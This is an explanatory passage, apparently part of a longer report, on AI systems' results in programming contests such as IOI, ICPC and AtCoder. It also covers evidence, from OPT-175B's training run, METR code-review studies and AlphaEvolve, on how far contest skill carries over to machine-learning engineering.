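At p = 1/2 the value is 1/2, with all the liquid going to A. The lowest value is 1/5, at p = 1/5, where the two ducts are worth the same. So the slower reservoir can receive at most 1/5 of a litre a minute. Sending 4/5 of the liquid towards B reaches that maximum, because B then receives 1/5 after the leak and A receives the remaining 1/5.

Finding the lowest point is quick because the values form a bowl, with no other dips where the search could get stuck. A ternary search first tries p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, where the values are 1/3 and 2/3. The value is higher at p = 2/3, so the lowest point can't lie beyond it, and the program discards that third of the range. Forty rounds shrink the range to less than a ten-millionth of its original width. With three reservoirs there are two priorities to choose, so the program runs a complete search over the second for every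 trial value of the first, which is why Lin and Cheng call the searches nested.

Each of these techniques is standard. The difficulty lies in seeing that they apply to a problem about valves.

### GenCluster: 5,000 attempts at every subtask

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, set out to reach a gold-medal score with a model that anyone can download. They built a harness called GenCluster around OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They borrowed much of the harness from o1-ioi, but used the model itself to rank the clusters.

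The model writes 5,000 programs for every subtask. As with o1-ioi, the harness then generates test inputs (100 here) and clusters the programs by their outputs. It takes the program with the longest reasoning from each cluster as a representative. Each representative goes through ten matches in a tournament, where the model reads two programs and picks the one it judges more likely to be correct. The harness ranks the clusters by their wins and submits programs from the top ones, up to 50 per problem.

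Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing from the same pool of programs for the IOI 2025 tasks, where the gold threshold was 438.3:

| Way of choosing up to 50 submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs are the most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random representative of each cluster | 406.49 |
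| Tournament, with the longest-reasoning representative | 446.75 |

Voting hardly helps, because on hard problems most programs are wrong and the most common answer is often wrong. The tournament adds well over 100 points, so the model can often tell that one program is better than another even when it rarely writes a correct one. The longest-reasoning rule did worse than chance here, although a similar rule was enough for o3. Perhaps o3's long reasoning contained more checking, or o3 was strong enough for almost any rule to work.

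GenCluster's score also rose with more attempts, but slowly, from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. The higher score comes from a single run and is only about eight points above the gold-medal threshold, so another run might have fallen short.

There were 195,000 programs, 5,000 for each of the 39 subtasks. Generating them took about 7.3 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, or about 37,000 per program on average. The tournament took another 7.3 billion. No student writes nearly that much in ten hours, though a large company could afford to generate that many tokens for a contest.

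### GenCorrect: learning from the verdicts

GenCluster uses the judge's feedback only to drop subtasks that it has solved. GenCorrect, the method that Ficek and colleagues introduced a year later, uses the feedback to improve the programs. It works in up to five rounds, each with these steps:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem.
2. The harness picks ten whose code differs as much as possible, and submits them.
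3. The judge returns a score on each subtask, and the harness records the best score so far on each.
4. In the next round, the model sees these scores and a few of the submitted programs. Its prompt tells it to pick one subtask that is not yet fully solved and work on that.

Five rounds of ten use up the IOI's 50 submissions exactly. The method also suits the IOI's scoring by subtask.

NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model averaged 291 points on the IOI 2025 tasks with a single attempt per problem. With GenCorrect, it reached 361 after one round and 468 after five. A 550-billion-parameter model scored lower after the first round, at 344, but finished at 502, so it seems to have made better use of the feedback. GenCorrect needs about 1,000 programs per problem, or 6,000 for the contest, roughly a thirtieth of GenCluster's total. However, the two methods were run with different models, so the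 reduction isn't all due to GenCorrect.

The gains were much smaller on the ICPC's 2025 problems. The smaller model's average rose from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4, and the larger model's from 9.0 to 9.6, with little or no progress after the first few rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's accept-or-reject verdicts contain too little information for the model to improve its solutions.

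They also count nine solved problems as a gold-medal result. That is generous, because Peking University solved nine and took silver, and a system that submits ten programs a round could collect up to 180 penalty minutes on a problem in its first round.

For the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA adapted the larger model and ran it live, before the tasks became public. NVIDIA followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the run was not an official entry and the IOI did not supervise it. The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once.

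In one adaptation, NVIDIA sped up the model by storing its numbers at lower precision and making other changes. The model could then write 3.7 times as fast, but the share of IOI 2025 points it earned with a single attempt fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. NVIDIA judged that the extra attempts would more than make up for this loss. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and chose the final ten using tests it had made itself.

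The live run scored 535.4. Five later runs of the ordinary method averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The difference of about 14 points may be due to the adaptations or to luck. The lowest of the five runs would have finished slightly behind the best human contestant.

### Which problems the models failed

A few months before the 2025 medals, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) published *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. They collected each problem while its contest was under way so that no solutions were online yet. Medallists from programming olympiads labelled the problems by the skills they require.

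The benchmark divides problems by Codeforces rating into easy (up to 2000), medium (above 2000 and up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. With one attempt per problem and no tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, solving 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model solved any of the hard problems. Repeated attempts raised the rating of the same model on a lower reasoning setting from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved no hard problems with ten attempts.

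The models did best on problems that mostly required known techniques, such as those that need an elaborate data structure or a long but orderly derivation. They did much worse on what Zheng and colleagues call observation-heavy problems, such as games and puzzles, where one insight makes the solution short. They also struggled with case work, in which a program must handle many special situations, because they tended to miss some.

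Zheng and colleagues then compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 125 by humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of its algorithms, but 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. Its programs also failed the sample inputs in the problem statement 45 more times. Humans would normally test their code on these samples before submitting, but o3-mini could not run code, so part of its weakness came from the test conditions.

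Newer models score far higher on the benchmark. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the open models gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 solved 66.4% and 83.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem. These overall figures don't show whether models can now solve the hard problems. The average problem in the original set was rated about 1830, so a model could probably reach 83.8% while failing most of the hard ones. The contests are better evidence, since OpenAI's systems solved every problem in Baku and at AtCoder, presumably including some that would count as hard.

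Performance can still vary a lot between problem sets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports results for an earlier small NVIDIA model on past Codeforces rounds. The model would have placed first among 12,948 contestants in one second-division round. In another, it solved three of the six problems and would have placed 587th among 15,624.

Interactive problems were another weakness in 2025, and this one has lasted longer. In these problems, the program doesn't receive its whole input at the start and has to ask the judge questions, in a fixed format and up to a set number. For example, the judge may hide a row of eight zeros and ones and ask for the position of the third zero. The program can ask for the sum of any run of consecutive digits. If the first four digits add up to 1, three of them are zeros, so the third zero is among them. If the first two also add up to 1, the third and fourth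 digits must both be zeros, and the answer is position 4.

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) tested models on 322 such problems. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, solved 80% and 74% of the easy problems with one attempt, but only 37% and 34% of the hard ones. With five attempts, they solved 60% and 49% of the hard problems. gpt-oss-120b, which reached a gold-medal score with GenCluster, solved 8% of the hard problems with one attempt. In 40% of its failures the program hung. Li and colleagues suspect that the model often treated the task as an ordinary one and wrote a program that sent no queries.

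Most failures by the two leading models were wrong answers from programs that had followed the rules of the exchange. When Li and colleagues revealed the hidden data at the start, models solved more problems, but wrong answers were still the main cause of failure, so part of the difficulty is algorithmic. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also used up their allowed questions in 10 to 12% of their failures. This happened less often with the weakest models, whose programs often broke down before reaching the limit.

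## Why might contest skill say little about engineering machine-learning systems?

Lin and Cheng name three skills when they compare the ICPC with engineering: understanding a complex problem, devising a logical plan with several steps, and implementing it flawlessly. Engineers need all three, but they also need many skills that a contest doesn't test. In a contest, someone else has already defined the problem, the program starts from an empty file, and a judge soon reports whether it works. An AI system could be superb at the three skills and still be of little use on a project where none of these conditions holds.

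### "Buggy Rover" beside a real training run

OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained in the winter of 2021–22, is a well-documented example of such a project. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and Meta wanted it to perform roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all of Meta's notes on developing the model, including the engineers' full logbook.

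| | "Buggy Rover" | Training OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A short text with exact limits and three worked samples | Roughly match GPT-3 |
| Length | Part of a five-hour contest | About two months for the final run |
| Existing code | None | Meta's own training code, and outside software such as NVIDIA's Megatron |
| Feedback | A verdict on each program, with 20 penalty minutes for a rejected one | Measurements from a run that occupies 992 graphics processors (GPUs) |
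| Hidden information | The judge's tests | Which machines are failing, and why training has gone wrong |
| Who decides that the work is good | The judge | The team, using benchmarks whose results it has to interpret |

Hardware failures caused much of the trouble. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that these failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over the two months, or more than one every two days. Each time, engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. They removed more than 100 machines in all. The team estimates that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts.

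Other failures were harder to place. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts its training text, and it should fall as training goes on. At times OPT-175B's loss climbed instead, and the engineers couldn't tell why from the loss alone. But they noticed that two other quantities tended to go wrong along with it. The signals in the model's final layer grew suddenly larger, and a number called the loss scaler crashed to zero. (The scaler is a multiplier that keeps very small values from being rounded to nothing in the GPUs' low-precision arithmetic.)

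The team turned this pattern into a rule of thumb for restarting training. They went back to a checkpoint where the scaler was still at least 1 and after which the signals were shrinking. They then lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, and training could continue. They also tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but it soon stopped making progress, so they returned to the old one. Resetting the scaler fixed only some divergences. Switching to a newer version of Megatron partway through the run steadied the signals and sped up training.

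Zhang and colleagues describe a correlation and some remedies but don't identify a root cause. They could hardly have found one, since isolating the effect of each change would have meant repeating long stretches of training on 992 GPUs with and without it. By contrast, a contestant can test an idea for "Buggy Rover" by writing the program and running it.

The team did use small trial runs, which take less compute. It left out parts of a public text collection because they had made training less stable in models with 1.3 billion parameters. But results from small runs may not hold in larger ones. A talk at the engineering conference @Scale about building OPT-175B covered this problem, along with numerical problems that appear only midway through training.

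Even deciding whether the finished model was good took judgement. The team compared it with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tests. On one of these, they ran GPT-3 themselves and couldn't reproduce its published score, which suggested that OpenAI had set up the test differently. So a gap between the two models on that test might come from the evaluation code.

The on-call engineers' logbook runs to 114 pages, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the training run. *OPT-175B* also estimates that the run made useful progress only 52 to 59% of the time. The estimate divides the computation the model needed by the speed of the GPUs to get the training time needed, then compares that with the 56 or 63 days the run took. The true share may be higher, because the estimate uses the fastest GPU speed that Zhang and colleagues report.

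Later training runs had similar trouble. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had to work in step, so the whole job restarted whenever one failed. The team kept four spare machines ready and still had hardware problems almost every week. Meta had about one failure every three hours when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training runs, found that engineers had to go through detailed logs by hand in 89.9% of cases.

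Engineers have automated some of this work. According to *L4*, a hardware failure wastes an average of 1.5 hours of training, and recovery takes another 5 to 10 hours. Even if every recovery took only five hours, a run that failed after every three hours of training would make about 1.5 hours of progress in every eight. Meta had presumably made recovery much quicker by the time of Llama 3, probably with software. *L4* also proposes a way to automate reading the logs. As such tools improve, engineers will increasingly be left with the faults that nobody has seen before.

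The OPT-175B run also makes engineering look less like a contest than it usually is, because on-call engineers write down what goes wrong. The same people presumably spent many days writing ordinary code with a clear purpose, which an AI system that does well at contests might handle easily.

### What quick feedback is worth

Speed of feedback may be the most important of these differences, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a project takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If it can't correct anything, its chance of success is

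0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Now suppose the agent notices every mistake at once and may retry each step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the chance of success is

(1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 95%

The agent is exactly as skilled as before. All of the improvement comes from finding out about mistakes in time to fix them.

Contests come fairly close to this ideal. The IOI's judge reports on every submission, and systems such as o3 also check their programs before submitting them. A contest result therefore shows how well a system performs with good feedback, and the system may do much worse without it.

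Real projects break the assumptions behind the 95%. If the agent notices only a share d of its mistakes, and a retry works with probability r, the chance of success becomes

(0.95 + 0.05 × d × r)^20

| Mistakes noticed | Retries that work | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| Half | Half | 47% |
| Half | 95% | 59% |
| All | Half | 60% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

An agent that misses half of its mistakes loses most of the benefit of retrying, even if its retries almost always work. Mistakes in preparing data are easy to miss. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, covers how to turn more than 2 trillion tokens of text into files that a training run can read. It tells engineers to choose the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before anything else, because changing it makes every file out of date. It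 also tells them to decide early how to pack documents together, because this changes the loss. An engineer who gets the packing wrong would see a slightly different loss curve and might never suspect the cause.

Retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the OPT-175B team had restarted from the same checkpoint with the same settings, the loss might well have diverged again, so they changed the learning rate and chose the checkpoint carefully. Retries also take more computer time the later an engineer finds the mistake. Redoing the tokenization of 2 trillion tokens can use up a project's whole allocation of computer time, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

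The calculation also underestimates the chance of success in other ways. Many mistakes in a real project do limited damage, and engineers can retry more than once. They can also create their own feedback by writing tests or monitoring a run. Small gains in reliability also have a large effect. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 20 steps 82% of the time without retries.

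Newer models seem better than older ones at trying something else when an action fails. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI-testing organisation METR, compares failed runs by two OpenAI models. Repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but only 2 of 32 for o1, a later reasoning model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, because o1's were on harder tasks.

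Accumulated mistakes also explain only part of why agents fail on long tasks. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error every minute, the tasks it completes half the time would be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times as long. So agents fail on shorter tasks more often than a constant risk would predict, probably because some tasks are much harder for them than others that take a person just as long.

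### Do messier tasks hold models back?

One way to test the sceptical argument is to compare models on tasks that take people equally long but differ in how much they resemble a contest. Kwa and colleagues did this with software and machine-learning engineering tasks that took skilled people between a minute and 30 hours. They scored each task on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works.

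Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They struggled most when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for information, and both conditions are rare in contests, which supports the sceptics. However, performance improved at a similar rate on both kinds of task, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Messiness seems to delay success without slowing progress, so it is not by itself a reason to expect models to keep failing at messy work.

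The finding covers only a limited range of messiness, because every task in the study had an automatic score. None was as messy as the OPT-175B run, where the engineers had to decide for themselves what counted as a fix. Kwa and colleagues say that real tasks rarely have automatic scoring, and that they often involve other agents and require high reliability. They don't rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the full range of work that software engineers do.

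They also tried models on a few changes that METR's staff had needed to make to METR's code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make such changes. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Both the contractors and the models lacked the maintainers' knowledge of how the code worked and why. A contest never tests this knowledge, because every contestant starts with the same problem statement. An AI agent on an engineering team would need to acquire it, perhaps by reading the code and its history. Until it did, a task that takes a maintainer ten minutes might be a long one for the agent.

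### Code that passes its tests

A contest program is finished when the judge accepts it, but an engineer's code also has to satisfy colleagues who will read it, change it and depend on it for years. METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied both standards to the same code. METR had earlier found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, and suspected that automatic scores were making the tools look more useful than they were.

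METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js (8 million lines of code) and hypothesis (100,000 lines). The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests.

One task resembles an easy contest problem. The agent had to write a function that extracts part of a string, counting each visible character as one. A family emoji, for instance, appears as one picture but is stored as several characters, and the function must never split it. The request specifies the function's exact form, and 26 tests check the results. But the code also needed documentation, its own tests and a style that matched the surrounding code before the project would accept it.

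The agent's code passed the original tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 of the tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the original tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the original tests had missed.

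METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the faults in a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers were METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have very high standards. Research code often has to work only once, so missing documentation might matter less, but a hidden fault in the core functionality might matter more because it could make an experiment give the wrong answer.

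METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a later, larger study with better reviewers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults and requests from 12 Python projects. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

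Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict as reviewers, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests. The unadjusted gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the original problem. The human solutions were also short, altering about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's earlier study.

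It's less clear whether the gap between the models' test scores and their scores from maintainers is growing. The scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best when released. On scikit-learn alone, the scores from maintainers rose faster than the test scores.

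METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, while a human developer usually revises a change after a colleague objects. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the study doesn't measure the gap for models from late 2026.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is just as good, and that requests in open-source projects often grow out of long exchanges between people and don't form clean tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark as "Flawed". But when METR checked 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, maintainers would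 have accepted a failed change for only 1 issue. So overly strict tests are unlikely to explain much of METR's result, and if anything they would make the models' test scores too low.

Contest judges have fewer such problems because problem-setters write the statement and the tests together, specifically for judging solutions. This makes contests better as measurements, but it also means that a contest score, even more than a SWE-bench score, leaves out the opinion of anyone who has to work with the code later.

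### Sutskever's two students

While METR's evidence concerns the work, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, points to a problem with the models themselves. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed, and gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

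Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever argued that models are an even more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem ever set and on generated variations of those problems.

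NVIDIA's contest models, which were trained on 22,000 problems and 1.2 million worked solutions, fit this description. It's harder to tell whether OpenAI's models do, because the company hasn't said how many contest problems the models' general training included.

Sutskever also thinks developers may train for benchmarks without quite meaning to. A team that wants good scores when its model comes out will look for training tasks that raise them. If models also generalize poorly, he argues, they will do much better on benchmarks than in real use.

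We expect the second student to do better because doing well after only 100 hours of practice is strong evidence of talent, whereas doing well after 10,000 hours could be the result of talent, practice or both. We don't assume that practice harms the first student. So the comparison is a good reason to treat a contest medal as weak evidence of general ability in a heavily trained model, but it gives no reason to think that the model lacks such ability.

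Patel asked Sutskever what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said that such students just have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. Patel then suggested that pretraining might count as the 10,000 hours of practice, since a model's training text already includes so much. Sutskever replied that pretraining has no real human counterpart, which somewhat weakens his comparison.

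Patel also saw two ways to address poor generalization. Developers could add many more kinds of training task, including ones that reward good judgement about a large body of code, or they could find a method that lets a model learn in one area and improve in another. If adding tasks works well enough, the failure of contest skill to transfer may not matter much to forecasters, because companies can train models on engineering directly. They would need a way to reward good engineering that tests can't measure. METR suggests that a language model might act as the judge, and that the gap between tests and human review would be less of a barrier if such judges gave useful rewards on messy tasks.

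### Contest winners at Google

Sceptics have often cited a remark about human contestants by Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google. He said in a talk that Google had used machine learning to find which of its hires did well. To his surprise, winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job", as quoted in *Berkson's paradox* (2015). He suggested that winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while the job rewards people who slow down and make sure things are right.

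Norvig later took most of this back. He wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and vanished once Google gathered more data. Contest winners are rare, and anyone who examines many rare traits in a small group will by chance find some that seem to matter. He added that it is then easy to make up a story to explain them. This presumably applies to his own explanation that winners were too hasty.

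Even a real correlation would have been hard to interpret, because Google studied only people it had hired. *Berkson's paradox* illustrates the problem using the example of a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on job performance, and accepts those with a total of at least 150. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, accepted students with 100 for contests need only 50 for job performance and average 75, while those with 60 for contests need at least 90 and average 95. The correlation is zero among all applicants but −0.5 among those accepted. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that the claim fails for the general population, since most people can't program at all.

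Norvig had already described a similar pattern in Google's interviews. In a passage reproduced in *Interviewing* (2010), he said that one of the best signs of later success was getting the worst possible score from one interviewer. This was presumably because Google would have hired someone with such a score only if the person had impressed the company in some other way.

Bartholomew Furrow (2017), who once led the engineering of Google's contest, Code Jam, makes the same case in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*. He thinks Google overvalued contests in hiring in the early 2000s. It hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result.

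Furrow also describes flaws in the study. It gave the winner of a major contest the same label as someone who had lost in a weak regional round. Its method could predict a person's overall performance, but the score for any single trait meant little because many traits overlapped. He recalls that senior engineers attacked the findings and that Google soon ended the project, though he warns that this is hearsay. He has an interest in defending contests too, but his points about hiring and labels don't depend on trusting him.

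This leaves almost no evidence from people that contest skill is bad for engineering, and little that it is good. Even if the two skills were moderately correlated, many champions could still be ordinary engineers. *Why the tails come apart* explains that whenever two traits are imperfectly correlated, other factors also affect them, so the people who are best at one are seldom the best at the other. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, contestants three standard deviations above average in contest skill would, on average, be only one and a half above average as engineers.

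Better data on people would still be a poor guide to AI systems. People who win medals have usually also learned, outside the contest, to ask what a vague request means or to doubt a result that looks too good. Contests don't test for these habits, and a model may have learned to solve contest problems without acquiring any of them.

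## Which parts of machine-learning engineering resemble a contest?

Meta's engineers couldn't repeat two months of training to find out whether a fix had worked, but an engineer speeding up a piece of code can just time it. One example is speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The slow version already gives the right output, so anyone can check a faster version against it within seconds. Shortening a training run or adjusting a model to do better on some metric is similar, but the feedback is slower.

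If AI systems can take over work such as writing faster kernels, they could speed up AI research even if they never handle anything as messy as the OPT-175B training run. AtCoder's heuristic division resembles this work more closely than the IOI and the ICPC do, because IOI and ICPC problems have a maximum score, whereas a kernel can often be made faster still.

### Contests with no known best answer

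In a heuristic contest, entrants write a program for a problem that is too hard to solve perfectly, and the judge scores how good its solutions are. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from past AtCoder contests, gives routing and scheduling as typical subjects. Entrants can keep testing their program and revising it based on the results until the contest ends.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave finalists one problem and ten hours. Finalists could resubmit every five minutes without penalty, but the ranking they saw was provisional. After the contest, AtCoder ran each entrant's last working submission on inputs not used for the provisional ranking. A program that did well only on the earlier inputs would have dropped in the final ranking.

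AtCoder invited 12 of the top-ranked human programmers and, for the first time, an AI system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025). The system was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI sponsored this contest too. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for the full ten hours without human help. It led for most of the day, but Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5%.

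An AI system first won a major contest of this kind on 14 December 2025. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, entered its ALE-Agent in an open four-hour AtCoder contest and announced in January 2026 that the agent had beaten all 804 human participants.

Entrants had to plan 500 steps of production in a factory with machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up the chain. In a much simpler version, an apple machine makes one apple a turn, and a builder makes one apple machine a turn. Over 10 turns, the apple machine makes 10 apples, while the builder's machines make 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. Over 500 turns, the totals are 500 and 124,750. The planning is hard because adding a machine high up the chain early can lead to far more apples by the end but produces none at first, and because the contest had several competing chains to choose between.

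ALE-Agent's program first built a plan with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, but sometimes accepts one that hurts so that the search doesn't get stuck. Small changes work badly here, because moving one purchase to another chain leaves both chains half-built. The program could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once, and Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, thought this had probably given it its advantage. He said the solution went beyond what the problem's author had expected.

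The author, Hiroomi Nochide, had thought the problem would be difficult for language models because it requires insight gained by experimenting. When he read the agent's logs, he didn't find the insight he had in mind, and he still judged humans better at the greedy part. The agent had won by trying an overwhelming number of variations. This is encouraging for automating kernel work, where trials are also quick, but less so for work where each trial takes a week.

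The agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times, and the run cost about $1,300, or $325 an hour. Anthropic's London engineering post pays in the same range, between £130 and £315 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. So the win wasn't especially cheap, although a company could start a hundred such agents in an afternoon and stop them that evening.

Before this win, the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in its contests, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). Its results to date corresponded to 66th place among AtCoder's active users.

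OpenAI's win in July 2026 was much more convincing. AtCoder ran that year's final over two days and advertised it as an exhibition match between humans and an OpenAI agent. It offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the agent and finished first (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026).

In *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, the Korean data journalist 안 describes the problem. Contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce light at 100 target levels of brightness. They could change the parts at most 200 times, so they needed an arrangement that could produce many levels with few changes.

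The organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans, and a human contestant led briefly on the second day, but OpenAI's agent finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score. That ratio depends on how AtCoder turns errors in brightness into points, so it doesn't mean the agent was seven times better. A more useful measure is Dębiak's guess, in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

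The system won the algorithm division the next day. During that contest, OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more test-time compute, according to The Decoder. If the heuristic entry was much the same, a fairly general system had overtaken the best specialists within a year.

These contests resemble performance engineering because both involve a long cycle of changing, running and scoring a program. AtCoder handles the remaining tasks of choosing the problem, writing the scoring formula and preparing the tests.

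### AlphaEvolve on Google's systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop on code that Google depends on. A programmer gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), about speeding up computation on encrypted data, describes the steps that follow. A language model writes changes to programs drawn from a database of earlier ones. The system compiles the new versions, runs the evaluator, and adds only the best of the correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety, such as programs of different lengths, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

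*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, in which the evaluator determines which programs survive. The user typically provides the evaluator. For a program that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre, the evaluator might replay a record of past jobs and measure how much capacity the program leaves idle.

| System | What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
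|---|---|---|
| Borg, which manages Google's data centres | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity recovered |
| Gemini training | How a kernel splits up large matrices | Kernel 23% faster on average, training time 1% shorter |
| Attention, a central operation in language models | The settings of a kernel | 32% faster |
| Spanner, a Google database | The rules for merging stored data | 20% less data written for each request |
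| A large model at Klarna, a payments company | The model and its training | Training twice as fast, with better quality |

The first three gains date from 2025, and the last two come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The Borg result is the most persuasive because its scheduling rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, according to AIwire (2025). A rule that worked only in tests would probably have caused problems by then.

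The Gemini figures show how a large gain on one part can become a small gain overall. Making a kernel 23% faster shortens its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. If this accounts for the whole 1% saving, the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. One percent of a very expensive training run is still a lot of money, and engineers can go on to speed up other kernels.

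Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve now regularly helps to design its next generation of TPUs, the chips on which it trains its models. In two days, the system found better rules for what to discard when a cache fills up, a job that had previously taken people months. Google doesn't say whether the two days include writing the evaluator. It is describing its own product, which became generally available to cloud customers in July 2026 (update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). It lists successes without saying how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell how often AlphaEvolve would help with a typical piece of slow code.

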